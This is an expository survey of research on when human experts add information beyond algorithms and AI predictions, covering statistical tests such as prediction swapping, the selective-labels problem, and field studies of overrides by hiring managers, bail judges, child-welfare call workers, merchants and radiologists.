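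Telling two whole datasets apart is easier than recognising a single slightly unusual patient. *Trust Issues* (2020) reports that, for tables of medical data, a model's uncertainty is not a reliable sign that an input is unfamiliar. In Ovadia and colleagues' experiment on text, most models had lower confidence on completely unrelated text, but only averages of several networks had consistently lower confidence on text about new topics.

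A detector that checks only inputs can't detect a change in the link between inputs and outcomes. A fever of 40°C is the same input whether the cause is a bacterium or a new virus. The detector may also miss a changed base rate, since no single patient needs to look unusual. Someone has to compare predictions with outcomes, or at least watch for sudden changes in the number of alerts, as the Michigan nurses in effect did.

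*Learning Complementary Policies for Human-AI Teams* (2023) describes a system that detects unusual cases and hands them all to a person. An adjustable setting determines how unusual a case must be to be flagged. This helps only if the person does better than the AI on the flagged cases. In Liu and colleagues' experiment, handing all the shifted cases to unaided people would have gained about one point on release terms, lost about two on reoffending and lost eight on professions.

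### When nobody knows how good the AI is

To discount the AI's 95%, the person needed figures for the chance of shift and for the AI's accuracy under it. In *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty*, Byun and Wilder (2026) ask what she can do without those figures. In their model, she and the AI each make a noisy estimate of some quantity. She knows how accurate she is and how her estimates vary with the AI's, because she can easily ask the AI many questions. She doesn't know how closely the AI's estimates follow the truth. She wants a rule that does at least as well on average as ignoring the AI, for every level of AI accuracy she considers possible.

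If she knew the AI's quality, any new information in its estimates would help her. Without that knowledge, she can remove the part of the AI's estimate that her own already predicts, and move her estimate a little way in the direction of the remainder. This is safe only if the remainder is sure to rise with the truth. Byun and Wilder prove that such a rule exists when

γ < δ × (share of the variation in her estimates that is noise).

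Here δ is the lowest covariance she considers possible between the AI's estimates and the truth, and γ is the highest she considers possible between her errors and the AI's. (A covariance is positive when two quantities tend to rise and fall together.) If γ is zero or negative, any useful AI meets the condition. If δ is 0.5 and 20% of her variation is noise, γ has to be below 0.1. If 60% is noise, γ can be as high as 0.3. When she and the AI share errors, she can safely use it only if it is good enough or she is noisy enough.

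For yes-or-no decisions, Byun and Wilder give a rule that keeps the person's own choice unless even a pessimistic reading of the AI's estimate justifies changing it. The person no longer needs a reason to override the AI. But someone who can say roughly how likely shift is will often do better by discounting the AI's confidence, because the cautious rule rejects AI advice that would help on average. The model also assumes that the person's own accuracy is known, which may not be true under shift. Byun and Wilder expect more uncertainty of this kind to make safe gains even harder to achieve.

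One study compared people's errors with those of GPT-5 and a smaller version of it. The correlation between the errors was 0.22 on 43 social science experiments and 0.96 on forecasts of world events. Asking the model to argue against the obvious answer lowered these to −0.34 and 0.50. The −0.34 was the only negative correlation among the twelve combinations of prompt and task, and in that case the cautious rule reduced the people's squared error by about 6%. The forecasting correlations may not hold for competent forecasters, because the human forecasts had a mean squared error of 0.51 before adjustment, while always answering 50% to yes-or-no questions gives 0.25.

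## How can one test whether people add information?

A doctor who finds a sign that is missing from the record knows she has evidence the AI lacks. But people often disagree with an algorithm without being able to point to specific evidence like this. A hospital deciding whether to let its staff override the algorithm can check past cases for evidence that their judgment adds information. Comparing how often the staff and the algorithm were right is not enough, because a person can predict much worse than an algorithm and still have useful information that it lacks.

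### Why comparing accuracy is the wrong test

In *Auditing for Human Expertise*, Alur, Laine and colleagues (2023) describe an outcome that depends on two factors, only one of which is available to the algorithm. The expert sees both but notices only whether each is high or low.

For example, suppose a typical hospital stay lasts 20 days. A patient's test results lengthen or shorten it by ten days, and the patient's situation at home, which is not in the record, lengthens or shortens it by one. The algorithm uses the test results and is always wrong by one day. The doctor adds a day for each factor that looks bad and subtracts a day for each that looks good, so she is always wrong by nine days. Her mean squared error is 81, compared with 1 for the algorithm. The best linear correction of her predictions would reduce it only to 40.5.

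Yet her predictions contain the information the algorithm is missing. If the algorithm predicts 30 days and the doctor predicts 20, her two adjustments must have cancelled out. The test results were bad, so the home situation must be good, and the right answer is 29 days. Someone who combined the two predictions in this way would never be wrong. A second doctor who considered only the test results would have a mean squared error of 82, almost the same as the first doctor's, but would add nothing to the algorithm.

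### Swapping predictions between similar cases

To tell these two doctors apart, Alur and colleagues compare patients whose inputs to the algorithm are identical. Any algorithm has to treat such patients alike. If a doctor's predictions reflect nothing beyond those inputs, it is a matter of chance which of two identical-looking patients gets the worse prediction. Exchanging the two predictions should then make them no less accurate on average. The test has five steps:

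1. Pair up past cases whose inputs are as similar as possible.
2. Measure the total error of the people's actual predictions in these pairs.
3. Toss a coin for each pair, swap the two predictions if it lands heads, and measure the total error again.
4. Repeat the third step many times, for example 1,000.
5. Find the share of repetitions in which the shuffled predictions had a smaller error than the actual ones, deciding ties by a coin toss.

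If that share is close to zero, the actual predictions fit the outcomes too well for chance, so the experts must be using something beyond the inputs. The test doesn't require a model of how the experts think or a particular algorithm to compare them with. The conclusion holds for every algorithm restricted to the same inputs.

The test is most reliable when the paired cases are identical. If they are only similar, experts may be responding to a difference that is also in the algorithm's data, and the test can wrongly suggest that they add information. This is a serious problem for images, which are almost never identical. In *Medical foundation models converge less under label supervision* (2026), a radiologist judged 300 times which of two chest X-rays was clinically more similar to a third. None of 18 public imaging models, each using its own measure of similarity, matched the radiologist's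 choices reliably more often than chance. Two X-rays that a model rates as similar may therefore look quite different to a radiologist.

### Physicians and a bleeding score

Alur and colleagues applied their test to 3,617 patients with acute gastrointestinal bleeding who came to three hospitals between 2014 and 2018. An emergency physician had to decide whether to hospitalise each patient. The researchers counted hospitalisation as the right decision if the patient needed an urgent procedure to stop the bleeding, died within 30 days, or went home and had to be readmitted within 30 days. About 42% of the patients met at least one of these criteria.

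The algorithm was the Glasgow-Blatchford score, which runs from 0 to 23 and combines nine patient characteristics, such as blood pressure and haemoglobin. It is far simpler than a modern AI model, but guidelines recommend it for deciding which patients can safely go home. In the table, sensitivity is the share of patients who need hospital care that the rule admits, and specificity is the share of patients who don't need it that the rule sends home.

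| Decision rule | Share hospitalised | Accuracy | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physicians | 86% | 55% | 99% | 24% |
| Score above 0 | 88% | 53% | 99% | 19% |
| Score above 1 | 80% | 60% | 98% | 33% |
| Score above 2 | 73% | 66% | 97% | 43% |
| Score above 7 | 40% | 79% | 73% | 84% |

The most accurate rule, admitting patients with a score above 7, was right 79% of the time, and the physicians only 55%. But the physicians were trying to avoid missing anyone. Out of 1,000 such patients, they would send home about four who needed hospital. The rule would send home about 113, but it would avoid about 350 needless admissions. The rule is better only if sending home a patient who needs hospital is less than about three times as bad as a needless admission.

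For the swapping test, Alur and colleagues formed 1,000 pairs of patients who matched on all nine inputs. A swap changes the number of errors only if the physicians hospitalised one patient in the pair and sent the other home, and only one of the two turned out to need hospital. The physicians hospitalised the right patient in 42 of the 44 pairs that met these conditions. Without extra information, they would have done so in about 22.

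With all 1,808 possible pairs, of which 265 did not match exactly, the physicians were right in 66 of the 70 pairs that mattered. Both results had p-values below 0.001. With only 100 pairs, six mattered and the physicians were right in five, which gave a p-value of 0.061. A small study could therefore easily miss real expertise.

Some of the physicians' extra information may have been about blood thinners, which can make bleeding worse. The score leaves them out, and a patient's record may not list them either. The score also reduces measurements such as haemoglobin to a few levels, so physicians may have learned something from the exact figures. Alur and colleagues found similar results when they defined the inputs differently. But the finding applies only to these inputs, and an algorithm that also used data on blood thinners might capture some of what the physicians added.

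### Indistinguishable cases

The swapping test can show that people add information on average, but a hospital also needs to know for which patients they do. Exact matches help little with this. *Integrating Expert Judgment and Algorithmic Decision Making* (Alur, Laine and colleagues, 2024) found 669 different combinations of the nine inputs in a random 80% of the same patients, most of them shared by only a handful of patients.

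*Human Expertise in Algorithmic Prediction* (Alur, Raghavan and Shah, 2024) uses larger groups of cases. It begins with a class of algorithms, such as all those a hospital could realistically run. Cases can have different inputs and still be indistinguishable, as long as the differences don't help any algorithm in the class predict the outcome. Formally, within a group of indistinguishable cases, the covariance between the predictions of any algorithm in the class and the outcome must lie between −α and α, where α is a small tolerance.

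Their method for adding human judgment, Algorithm 1, first uses techniques from multicalibration to group past cases that are indistinguishable from one another. Within each group, it then estimates how the outcome depends on the expert's prediction alone. If experts answer only yes or no, this means estimating how often the outcome occurred after a yes and how often after a no. For a new case, a developer finds its group and looks up the rate for the expert's answer. In a group where the expert adds no information, the two rates are the same, so her answer doesn't change the prediction.

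Alur and colleagues prove that in every group

error with the expert ≤ error of the best algorithm in the class − 4*c*² + 2α,

where the errors are mean squared errors and *c* is the covariance between the expert's predictions and the outcome within the group.

For example, suppose half of a group of 100 patients are ill and α is zero. No algorithm in the class can do better than giving everyone a 50% probability of illness, for an error of 0.25. Now suppose a doctor flags 50 patients, 40 of whom are ill, leaving ten ill patients among the other 50. Predicting 80% for the patients she flags and 20% for the rest reduces the error to 0.16. Here *c* is 0.15, so the formula guarantees an improvement of 0.09, which exactly matches the actual reduction. With a tolerance of 0.02, the guaranteed improvement would be 0.05.

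The guarantee assumes that the developer knows the groups and the two numbers exactly. In practice, the developer estimates both from a limited number of past cases.

An expert can add information to a class of algorithms in two ways. She may have private information, or she may draw a conclusion from the shared inputs that no algorithm in the class can draw. A richer class of algorithms can remove the second advantage but not the first.

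Another experiment in the same paper shows that the choice of inputs matters. People looked at photographs of groups who had tried to solve an "escape the room" puzzle and guessed which groups had succeeded. The algorithms received 33 features of each photograph, such as the number of people in it. The researchers' best predictor was right 72.2% of the time, compared with 67.3% for the most accurate set of participants. Yet within every group of photographs that the algorithms could not tell apart, the participants' guesses carried information, even when the participants had received no training. The photographs evidently contained clues that the algorithms could not find in the 33 features.

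### Automating the decision for some patients

In the emergency-room study, Alur and colleagues chose the class of decision trees with at most three successive questions about a patient. They used 2,893 patients to form seven groups that no such tree could usefully divide further, and kept 724 patients for testing. Within these groups, the physicians' decisions were still related to which patients needed hospital care.

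However, the physicians' decisions improved predictions only slightly on average. Predicting the group's average risk for each patient gave a mean squared error of 0.1442. Adding the physicians' decisions reduced it to 0.1362, but the difference was not statistically significant. This is consistent with the result of the swapping test because physicians hospitalised 86% of patients, so their decisions distinguished between similar patients only occasionally, even though they were usually right when they did.

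For each group, a hospital could also choose to hospitalise everyone, send everyone home or leave the decision to the physician, which gives 3⁷ = 2,187 possible policies. One policy leaves decisions to physicians only in the group where their judgment adds most, and automates the other 86% of decisions. Among patients who could have gone home, it would reduce the share admitted from 77.0% to 53.6%. But its sensitivity is 97.4%, below both the physicians' 99.7% on the same test patients and the 99% minimum that international guidelines set for an algorithm.

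Per 1,000 patients, this policy would avoid about 136 needless admissions but send home about ten more patients who needed hospital. It is worth adopting only if such a mistake is less than about 14 times as bad as a needless admission. The estimate is also fragile because it rests on few missed patients. Among the roughly 300 test patients who needed hospital, the percentages correspond to about eight missed under the policy and one under the physicians. Alur and colleagues also compared the policies on these same test patients, so the best-looking policies may stand out partly by chance.

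Much of the policy's benefit doesn't require physicians. In the full set of patients, a rule of admitting everyone with a score above 2 had a sensitivity of 97% and needlessly admitted 57% of those who could have gone home. Asking physicians about one group in seven seems to gain only a few percentage points over that rule.

### X-rays that eight algorithms called positive

Alur, Raghavan and Shah also applied their method to chest X-rays. They tested how well eight algorithms from the leaderboard of a public competition, all from 2021 or earlier, detected atelectasis, a partial or complete collapse of the lung, in 500 X-rays. They treated the majority opinion of five radiologists as the correct answer. Three other radiologists did about as well as the algorithms overall.

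All eight algorithms gave a positive answer for 148 of the X-rays, so they recognised none of the healthy lungs in this group. The radiologists recognised between 19% and 48% of these, but missed between 7% and 27% of the collapsed lungs. The reported percentages imply that 106 of the 148 lungs were collapsed and 42 were not, which gives the counts below.

| | Answers of "not collapsed" | Of these, correct | Correct on all 148 |
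|---|---|---|---|
| Each algorithm | 0 | – | 106 |
| Radiologist 1 | 35 | 18 | 107 |
| Radiologist 2 | 49 | 20 | 97 |
| Radiologist 3 | 15 | 8 | 107 |

Alur and colleagues measured performance by correlation with the correct answer, and in this group all three radiologists did better than every algorithm. An algorithm that always gives the same answer has no correlation with the correct one. The radiologists did less well by number of correct answers. Letting them overrule the algorithms would have gained one correct answer for each of two radiologists and lost nine for the third.

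The radiologists' answers still carried information. The lung was collapsed 79% of the time when the first radiologist answered "collapsed" and 49% of the time when she answered "not collapsed". Knowing her answer improves the estimated probability, even though acting on it barely changes the number of mistakes.

The radiologists in this study saw only the X-ray, as the algorithms did, so the information they added must have come from something in the image that the algorithms' answers did not reflect. Physicians who had also examined the patients might have added more. However, the groups were based on the algorithms' yes-or-no answers, and the numerical scores behind those answers might have separated some of the 148 cases. Using other radiologists' opinions as the correct answer may also have favoured the radiologists, since a mistake that radiologists tend to share would count as correct.

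The method gave similar results for two of the four other conditions in the study, fluid around the lungs and solidified lung tissue. The pattern looked the same for the other two, an enlarged heart and fluid in the lungs, but there were too few cases to be sure.

Nobody seems to have published a repeat of this analysis with newer imaging models, so we don't know whether they leave such groups. Some current general-purpose models do leave room for people to help. In *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image* (2026), Google's open model Gemma 4 26B answered 69% of the questions about X-rays correctly. The majority answer of three radiologists was right about 11 percentage points more often on the same questions, although the difference was no longer statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. One of the three radiologists was less accurate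 than the model, at 59%. These averages don't show whether the radiologists could correct the model in cases that many models rate as equally clear.

### How much is the added information worth?

Whether people add information and whether the information would change a decision are separate questions. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making*, answer the second by imagining an ideal decision maker who knows exactly how often each combination of signals goes with each outcome. The value of a person's judgment to someone who already has the AI's prediction is

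best expected payoff with both − best expected payoff with the AI's prediction alone.

This is the marginal value of information from Amin and colleagues' model with the person and the AI exchanged.

For the 148 X-rays, the value of a radiologist's answers depends heavily on how bad each kind of mistake is. If both kinds are equally bad, following the first radiologist would avoid one mistake. The ideal decision maker would ignore the second radiologist, because most of the lungs she called healthy were collapsed. If a false alarm is twice as bad as a missed collapse, treating all 148 lungs as collapsed would do as much harm as 84 missed collapses. Following the first radiologist would reduce this to 65, and following the second would reduce it to 73. If a missed collapse is twice as bad as a false alarm, none of the three radiologists' answers would change a decision, so they have no value.

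Guo and colleagues estimate such values from data by training two statistical models. One predicts the outcome from the AI's prediction alone, and the other also uses the person's judgment, which can be a number or free text such as a radiology report. They use each model's probabilities to choose the best available decisions, then compare the average payoffs. The same calculation can measure how much an AI adds to a person's judgment.

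They tested the second direction with 421 people who guessed house prices from six features. They labeled two of the features "Feature X" and "Feature Y", so people could make little sense of them. One AI used all six features, with some noise added to lower its accuracy, and the other used only the four that people could understand. The two AIs were about equally accurate alone, with average errors of about 14%, but the first had more to add to people's guesses. If people had used its information perfectly, their error would have fallen by 4.6 percentage points, compared with 2.0 for the second AI.

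In practice, the two AIs reduced people's errors by almost the same amount, 6.2 and 6.0 percentage points. These reductions could exceed the calculated values because people had not been using their own information perfectly. The reductions differed more when the researchers highlighted the features through which the AI added most to people's judgment, at 6.9 points for the first AI and 5.3 for the second. An AI with more to add may therefore need to show people which features carry its extra information. Guo and colleagues designed the task so that one AI would have something to add, and they describe the experiment as a proof of concept.

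They also measured how much information radiologists' written reports add to five image models when predicting whether blood tests showed signs of heart trouble. The reports added information to every model, and vice versa. The information the reports added may not have come from the images, because radiologists working in a hospital may also know why a doctor ordered the X-ray. *ComplLLM* (2026) trains a language model to pick out the findings in a report that an image model's prediction missed or gave too little weight. A doctor could check a list of such findings more easily than a single number for the value of the report.

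People often leave much of the available information unused. In data on 5,524 people who judged whether videos were fake, an AI's predictions captured about 65% of the value of all the recorded information. People alone captured about 15%, and people with the AI's help captured about 30%. Paying attention to flickering faces could have helped people more than it could have helped the AI.

All these values are upper limits because they describe what an ideal decision maker could gain. An earlier paper on the approach, *Unexploited Information Value in Human-AI Collaboration* (2024), lists this as a limitation. Private information can also make the upper limit wrong. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (Guo, Ustun and Hullman, 2025) points out that a limit calculated from recorded features assumes the records contain everything relevant that the person could see, so a doctor who notices an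 unrecorded sign at the bedside could exceed it.

### When nobody sees the outcome

All of these methods require data on how past cases turned out, but the decision itself can prevent anyone from finding out. If a bank refuses a loan, for example, no one learns whether the applicant would have repaid it. Researchers call this the selective-labels problem.

D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, describes encountering this problem while consulting for a company exploring machine learning for decisions about very small loans. When loan officers had approved an application that the AI would have refused, the repayment records showed who was right. But there were no such records for applications the officers had refused and the AI would have approved, because no loan was made. The company could therefore check the officers' overrides only when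 they had approved a loan, and an officer who refused applicants on a mistaken hunch would never find out.

Suppose a lender has 1,000 applications, and the AI would have approved 100 that the officers refused. The lender can't observe whether those 100 applicants would have repaid. They would raise the officers' accuracy relative to the AI's by 10 percentage points if all of them would have defaulted, and lower it by 10 if all would have repaid. The difference in accuracy could lie anywhere in a range 20 percentage points wide, even if the lender knew whether each of the other 900 applicants would repay.

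If the officers had private information, the refused applicants differed from the approved ones in ways the records don't show, so outcomes from similar approved applicants can't reliably fill the gap. The missing outcomes are thus hardest to estimate in the cases where people's judgment might be most valuable. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) finds that without further assumptions, data that lack the refused applicants' outcomes can only narrow an algorithm's performance to a range.

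A trial that randomly assigns people to decide with or without an AI's help can identify exactly how much the help changes the quality of their decisions, even though some outcomes are missing. D'Amour explains this result, which comes from Ben-Michael and colleagues. It assumes that an outcome depends only on the decision, not on who made it or how. The AI's performance on its own would still be known only to within a range.

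The emergency-room study had a milder form of this problem. If the physician sent a patient home, the patient could not have an urgent procedure in hospital without coming back, which might make the physician's decision look right even if it was wrong. Alur and colleagues argue that the effect was limited, because they could see readmissions and because a specialist usually decided later whether to perform a procedure.

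### When the decision changes the outcome

The swapping test is harder to interpret when people's decisions are meant to change what happens. *Discretion in the Loop* (Schechtman, Brandon and colleagues, 2025) applied a version of it to an advising programme at Georgia State University. An algorithm flagged students at risk, and five advisors worked with 520 students over several years, recording which of 20 interventions they used at each meeting. Among students who looked alike in the data available to an algorithm, five of the interventions were related to later results, such as grades or staying enrolled. Schechtman and colleagues estimate that in about two-thirds of their interventions, the advisors plausibly targeted the right students by using information an algorithm did not have.

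Schechtman and colleagues prove that observational data alone cannot establish that advisors chose the right students. If advice to see the instructor helped everyone equally, students who received it would do better than similar students who did not, even if the advisors had chosen them at random. The advisors' notes do support the idea that they chose well, because the notes mention money problems, career plans and personal circumstances that the algorithm had no access to.

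### From a group of cases to a single override

Human judgment that adds information now may add less later. Alur, Raghavan and Shah's guarantee assumes that new cases come from the same population as past ones. If a hospital started recording patients' use of blood thinners, or treating a different kind of patient, it would have to form the groups again and check what the physicians still added.

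Even with a stable population and complete outcomes, these tests only measure results across many cases. The emergency-room study pooled decisions by physicians at three hospitals, so some physicians may have added a lot of information and others none. When the first radiologist called 35 lungs healthy that the algorithms called collapsed, the test could not show which 18 of her answers were correct. A physician who wants to send home a patient with a high bleeding score can't justify that by citing the 42 pairs out of 44. She needs a fact about this patient that the score leaves out and that makes the bleeding less dangerous.

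## When people do override, are they right?

Researchers have studied overrides in hiring, bail hearings, child protection and retail. Most of these studies found that overrides made results worse on average, as Meehl and his colleagues had warned. But some people did better than the algorithm they overrode.

Judging an override requires knowing what would have happened if the person had followed the algorithm. But a manager who turns down an applicant never learns how long the applicant would have stayed in the job. Each study therefore needs a substitute for the missing outcome, and the reliability of its conclusion depends on how accurate that substitute is.

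### Managers who overruled a hiring test

In *Discretion in Hiring* (2015), Hoffman, Kahn and Li studied 15 firms that hired people for a simple service job, similar to data entry or call-centre work. The firms had begun to give applicants an online test. A program rated each applicant green, yellow or red, based on which answers had correlated with good performance among past workers. The firms encouraged managers to use the rating but let them hire whomever they liked.

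Hoffman and colleagues judged hires by how long they stayed, because the firms had paid for several weeks of training and half of the workers who had left did so within 99 days. Introducing the test lengthened stays by about a quarter, so the ratings were useful. But workers rated green stayed only 11% longer than those rated yellow, so a manager who learned something important in an interview could have had good reason to overrule the test.

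Hoffman and colleagues counted an exception each time a manager hired one applicant over another with a better rating. To compare managers who faced different applicants, they divided the number of exceptions by the largest number possible. Suppose a manager has six green and four yellow applicants for three jobs, and hires two greens and one yellow. The yellow applicant was hired over four greens, which makes four exceptions. Hiring three yellows would have made 18, the most possible, so the manager's exception rate is 4/18, or 22%. That was also the average rate in the data, which covered 91,000 hires and 445 managers.

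A high rate could mean that a manager is well informed or that he has poor judgment. In Hoffman and colleagues' model, a manager hires the applicants for whom he expects the highest value of

(1 − *k*)*a* + *kb*.

Here *a* is the worker's value to the firm, *b* is anything else that attracts the manager to the applicant, and *k* is the weight he gives it. He has only a noisy impression of *a*. A clearer impression leads him to make more exceptions and better hires. A larger *k* also leads to more exceptions, but to worse hires. So if managers who make many exceptions hire worse workers, better information cannot be the only reason for the exceptions.

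Managers who made more exceptions hired workers who left sooner. At the same location and with similar applicants, a manager whose exception rate was one standard deviation higher hired workers whose stays were about 6% shorter. The test also helped less where managers overruled it more. It lengthened stays by about 26% at a location with an average exception rate, but by only about 9% at one a standard deviation above average.

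Nobody assigned managers at random to make exceptions, so the result could have other explanations. The data do not include job offers, for example, so a manager whose green applicants all turned him down would look as if he had overruled the test. This is less likely when there are at least as many green applicants as jobs, and the result held in those cases too.

Hoffman and colleagues also found a partial substitute for the missing outcomes, because managers sometimes hired a passed-over applicant in a later month. When a manager had passed over applicants for a red one, the greens stayed 14% longer than the red and the yellows 12% longer. Greens passed over for a yellow stayed about 4% longer, but that difference was too small to be reliable. These passed-over applicants may have been better than those who were never hired, since a manager did eventually choose them.

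### Bail judges who overruled a risk score

*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) examines decisions about whether defendants in a large US city should wait for trial at home or in jail. In 2016, the city adopted an algorithm that scores each defendant's risk of a new arrest by adding up points for facts such as age and previous arrests. It recommends jail for the roughly 16% of defendants with the highest scores, but judges may override it for any reason. In 37,855 cases between 2016 and 2020, the 62 judges overrode 54% of the recommendations to detain and 12% of the recommendations to release.

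A judge may override the algorithm because she wants to release more people overall, which is not a mistake about who is risky. Angelova and colleagues therefore compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate. For a judge who released 80% of defendants, they estimated how many would have missed court or been arrested again if she had released the 80% with the lowest risk scores.

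This estimate has a selective-labels problem because some of those defendants were jailed and had no chance to misbehave. Angelova and colleagues addressed this using the court's schedule, which assigned judges to cases more or less at random, so the judges faced similar defendants. Some judges released nearly everyone below a given score, so the misconduct rate in their cases was close to what it would have been if the whole group had been released. Angelova and colleagues plotted the misconduct rate in each judge's cases against the judge's release rate, then extended a line through the points to a release rate of 100%.

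Overrides raised the misconduct rate among released defendants by an estimated 2.4 percentage points on average, to about 16%. About 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm, and 69% did worse than they would have by releasing the same number of people at random.

The averages show how judges could do worse than chance. Of every 1,000 defendants, the judges released about 830, and 132 of these missed court or were arrested again. Releasing all 1,000 would have raised that number to an estimated 147. The 170 defendants in jail would have added 15 cases, a rate of 9%, compared with about 16% among those the judges released.

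However, the estimate of 147 has a margin of error of about 20, so the jailed defendants may have been as risky as the others. The share of judges who did worse than chance is also uncertain, plausibly anywhere from about 40% to nearly all. The evidence that most judges did worse than the algorithm is much stronger.

### What set the better judges apart

The other 10% of judges, about six of the 62, did better than the algorithm, though this share also has a margin of error of about 12 percentage points. The differences between judges persisted over time, which suggests they were not just luck. When Angelova and colleagues split the period in half, a judge's performance in the first half predicted performance in the second, with a correlation of 0.64 after they adjusted for noise.

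To look for causes, they formed a somewhat larger group of better judges, which included every judge whose estimated probability of doing worse than the algorithm was below 90%. This group's misconduct rate was 1.5 points below the algorithm's, while the remaining judges' rate was 3.5 points above it. Luck may exaggerate this gap, because they used the same cases to group the judges and to compare them.

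The better judges overrode the algorithm about as often as the others, and at similar risk scores. Years of experience, political party and a law degree did not reliably predict which judges were better. Former police officers were about 25 percentage points less likely to be among the better judges, but this was the only clear result among eight characteristics, so it could be a coincidence.

The judges seem to have differed mainly in how they used information the algorithm lacked. Angelova and colleagues trained a model to predict each group's decisions from the algorithm's inputs alone. If the judges had followed these predictions, both groups would have had almost the same misconduct rate. Compared with the predictions, the better judges' actual decisions were more accurate and the other judges' were less accurate.

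Judges got most of the extra information from a written report, because they usually made up their minds before the hearing, which lasted less than five minutes. The less accurate judges were more reluctant to release people who had no telephone number or lived in another state, although neither fact predicted misconduct well. In a survey, they also gave more importance to demographic facts such as race, while the more accurate judges gave more importance to mental health, drug use and financial resources.

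The less accurate judges also reacted to events unrelated to the case in front of them. After they saw a defendant who had been arrested for a serious violent crime while awaiting trial for something else, their release rate for other defendants fell by about 5.6 percentage points over the next four shifts. The better judges' release rate hardly changed.

The better judges may have done well partly by preventing misconduct, not just by predicting it. They were more likely to order supervision, or drug and alcohol conditions, for the people they released. If these measures worked, the judges' overrides would have been good decisions, but not necessarily because they knew more about the defendants.

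The bail study also provides little evidence about people who examine a case closely, because its judges rarely asked the defendant a question. A doctor at the bedside, by contrast, can look for a sign that would settle the matter.

### Child-welfare workers who saw the wrong scores

In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, call workers decide which reports of possible child abuse or neglect to investigate. In August 2016, the county gave them a program that used government records to produce a risk score from 1 to 20. Its developers had trained it on reports from 2010 to 2014. If the program scored a child's risk of removal from home at 18 or more, a worker needed a supervisor's approval not to investigate.

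The county later discovered that some of the program's database queries had wrongly returned zeros, so workers had seen some incorrect scores. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) recalculated the scores for reports received up to December 2017. They could then compare cases that had the same displayed score but different correct scores. If workers had followed only the displayed scores, they would have investigated the same share of cases with higher and lower correct scores.

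When the screen showed a score between 11 and 15, workers investigated nearly 60% of the cases whose correct score was higher and about 30% of the others. Among cases that should have needed a supervisor's approval to drop, workers investigated about the same share whatever score they saw.

Workers were less good at noticing scores that were too high. They still investigated 57% of the cases that the program wrongly marked as needing approval to drop, compared with 66% of all the cases it marked. Exaggerated scores below the highest ones made little difference to their decisions. De-Arteaga and colleagues cite a study of Maryland judges who received mistaken sentencing recommendations. The judges discounted recommendations that were too harsh, but for violent offences they were more likely to go along with ones that were too lenient.

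The Allegheny study mainly compares overrides with the recalculated score, so a "correct" override is one that agrees with the repaired program. That agreement doesn't establish that the child was in danger. De-Arteaga and colleagues also looked at what happened after a social worker visited the family. Among families with displayed scores between 11 and 15, the agency opened a case for more than half of those whose score had been too low, compared with 15% of the others. This supports the call workers' judgment, but it covers only the families they chose to investigate.

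The recalculation is also imperfect because some records may have changed as a case developed, for example when staff identified a different adult as the suspected abuser. If an investigation led to such a change, the worker's decision to investigate could have raised the recalculated score. De-Arteaga and colleagues think these changes affected the scores less than the faulty queries did.

The workers probably caught the errors because they could still look up the original records and had learned to make these decisions before the program existed. They had information that the program should have had too. Their success doesn't conflict with the bail judges' failure, because most of the judges were overriding an algorithm that worked as intended. De-Arteaga and colleagues leave open whether call workers who had always had a score would do as well.

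### Merchants who overrode a retailer's decision tool

Overrides can also help with some products and hurt with others at the same company. In *Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants’ Discretionary Power*, Kesavan and Kushwaha (2020) studied merchants at a car parts retailer who could override a data-driven decision tool. Their overrides significantly reduced profit overall, but the merchants did better than the tool on products whose sales were still growing and worse on mature and declining products.

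A growing product has a short sales history, so a merchant may know something about future demand that isn't in the data yet. Unpredictable demand alone would not explain the pattern, because demand for a declining product is also changing.

Because this was a field experiment, Kesavan and Kushwaha didn't have to rely on comparing managers who chose to override often with those who didn't. They also measured success by profit on each product, which is close to what the company wanted. That measure could still mislead, for example if a merchant stocked an unprofitable part to keep the business of a garage that bought many other things.

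### Radiologists with and without the patient's history

The studies so far observed people who already had different information, but in the radiology experiment described earlier, Agarwal and colleagues controlled what each person knew. In one version, radiologists read the same patient's X-ray four times: with the AI's probabilities, with the patient's history, with both, and with neither. The readings were at least two weeks apart so that the radiologists would be less likely to remember the X-ray. The AI was a 2019 classifier trained on about 250,000 X-rays.

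The patient history that improved the radiologists' diagnoses included vital signs, laboratory results and the treating doctor's reasons for ordering the scan. The improvement is good evidence that private information can be valuable, because Agarwal and colleagues varied the conditions themselves and didn't have to match similar radiologists or patients.

In their results, the AI's predictions helped radiologists who had been uncertain about a case but harmed those who had been confident. Some of the confident ones evidently moved towards the AI when they should have kept their own answer. Counting only bad overrides misses these cases, because the radiologists went along with the AI.

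The confidence-gap rule would have been good advice here, since under it a confident radiologist should disregard an uncertain AI. The studies of managers, judges and call workers cannot be used to test the rule, because they did not record how confident people were when they overrode.

The five specialists who set the right answers could have made the same mistake, but Agarwal and colleagues got similar results when they defined the right answer in many other ways.

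### Goals that researchers did not measure

An override can look like a mistake because the person was pursuing a goal that the researchers did not measure. De-Arteaga and colleagues point out that call workers are supposed to consider more than risk. For example, a worker who completely agrees with a report's high score might still drop it because the agency has just investigated the same family.

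Managers who overruled the hiring test could have been looking for people who would work faster, even if they left sooner. Workers who stay 6% less time have to complete about 6% more tasks an hour to finish as many before they leave, or about half a task more than the average of 8.4. Hoffman and colleagues had hourly output for about a quarter of all hires. When a manager's exception rate was one standard deviation higher, hires completed about 0.1 fewer tasks an hour, and a gain of more than about 0.08 was unlikely.

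Speed therefore can't justify the exceptions, at least at the six firms that supplied these data. Teamwork can't either, because each person worked alone on a single kind of task. Managers may have valued something else, such as shared interests with an applicant. Hoffman and colleagues' model counts both such preferences and honest mistakes as *b*, and the data cannot separate them.

The law gave the bail judges only one purpose, to release most defendants while limiting missed court dates and new crimes. Still, a judge who cared more about violent crime than about missed court dates could look inaccurate only because the main measure counts them equally. To check for this, Angelova and colleagues repeated their analysis for each kind of misconduct, and then with each kind weighted by its cost to society. With the weights, 91% of judges did worse than the algorithm.

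They also checked whether judges were giving up accuracy for racial fairness. About a third of the judges had smaller racial gaps than the algorithm in how they treated defendants who posed the same risk. But the more accurate judges also tended to be fairer, so a trade-off can't explain why most judges did badly.

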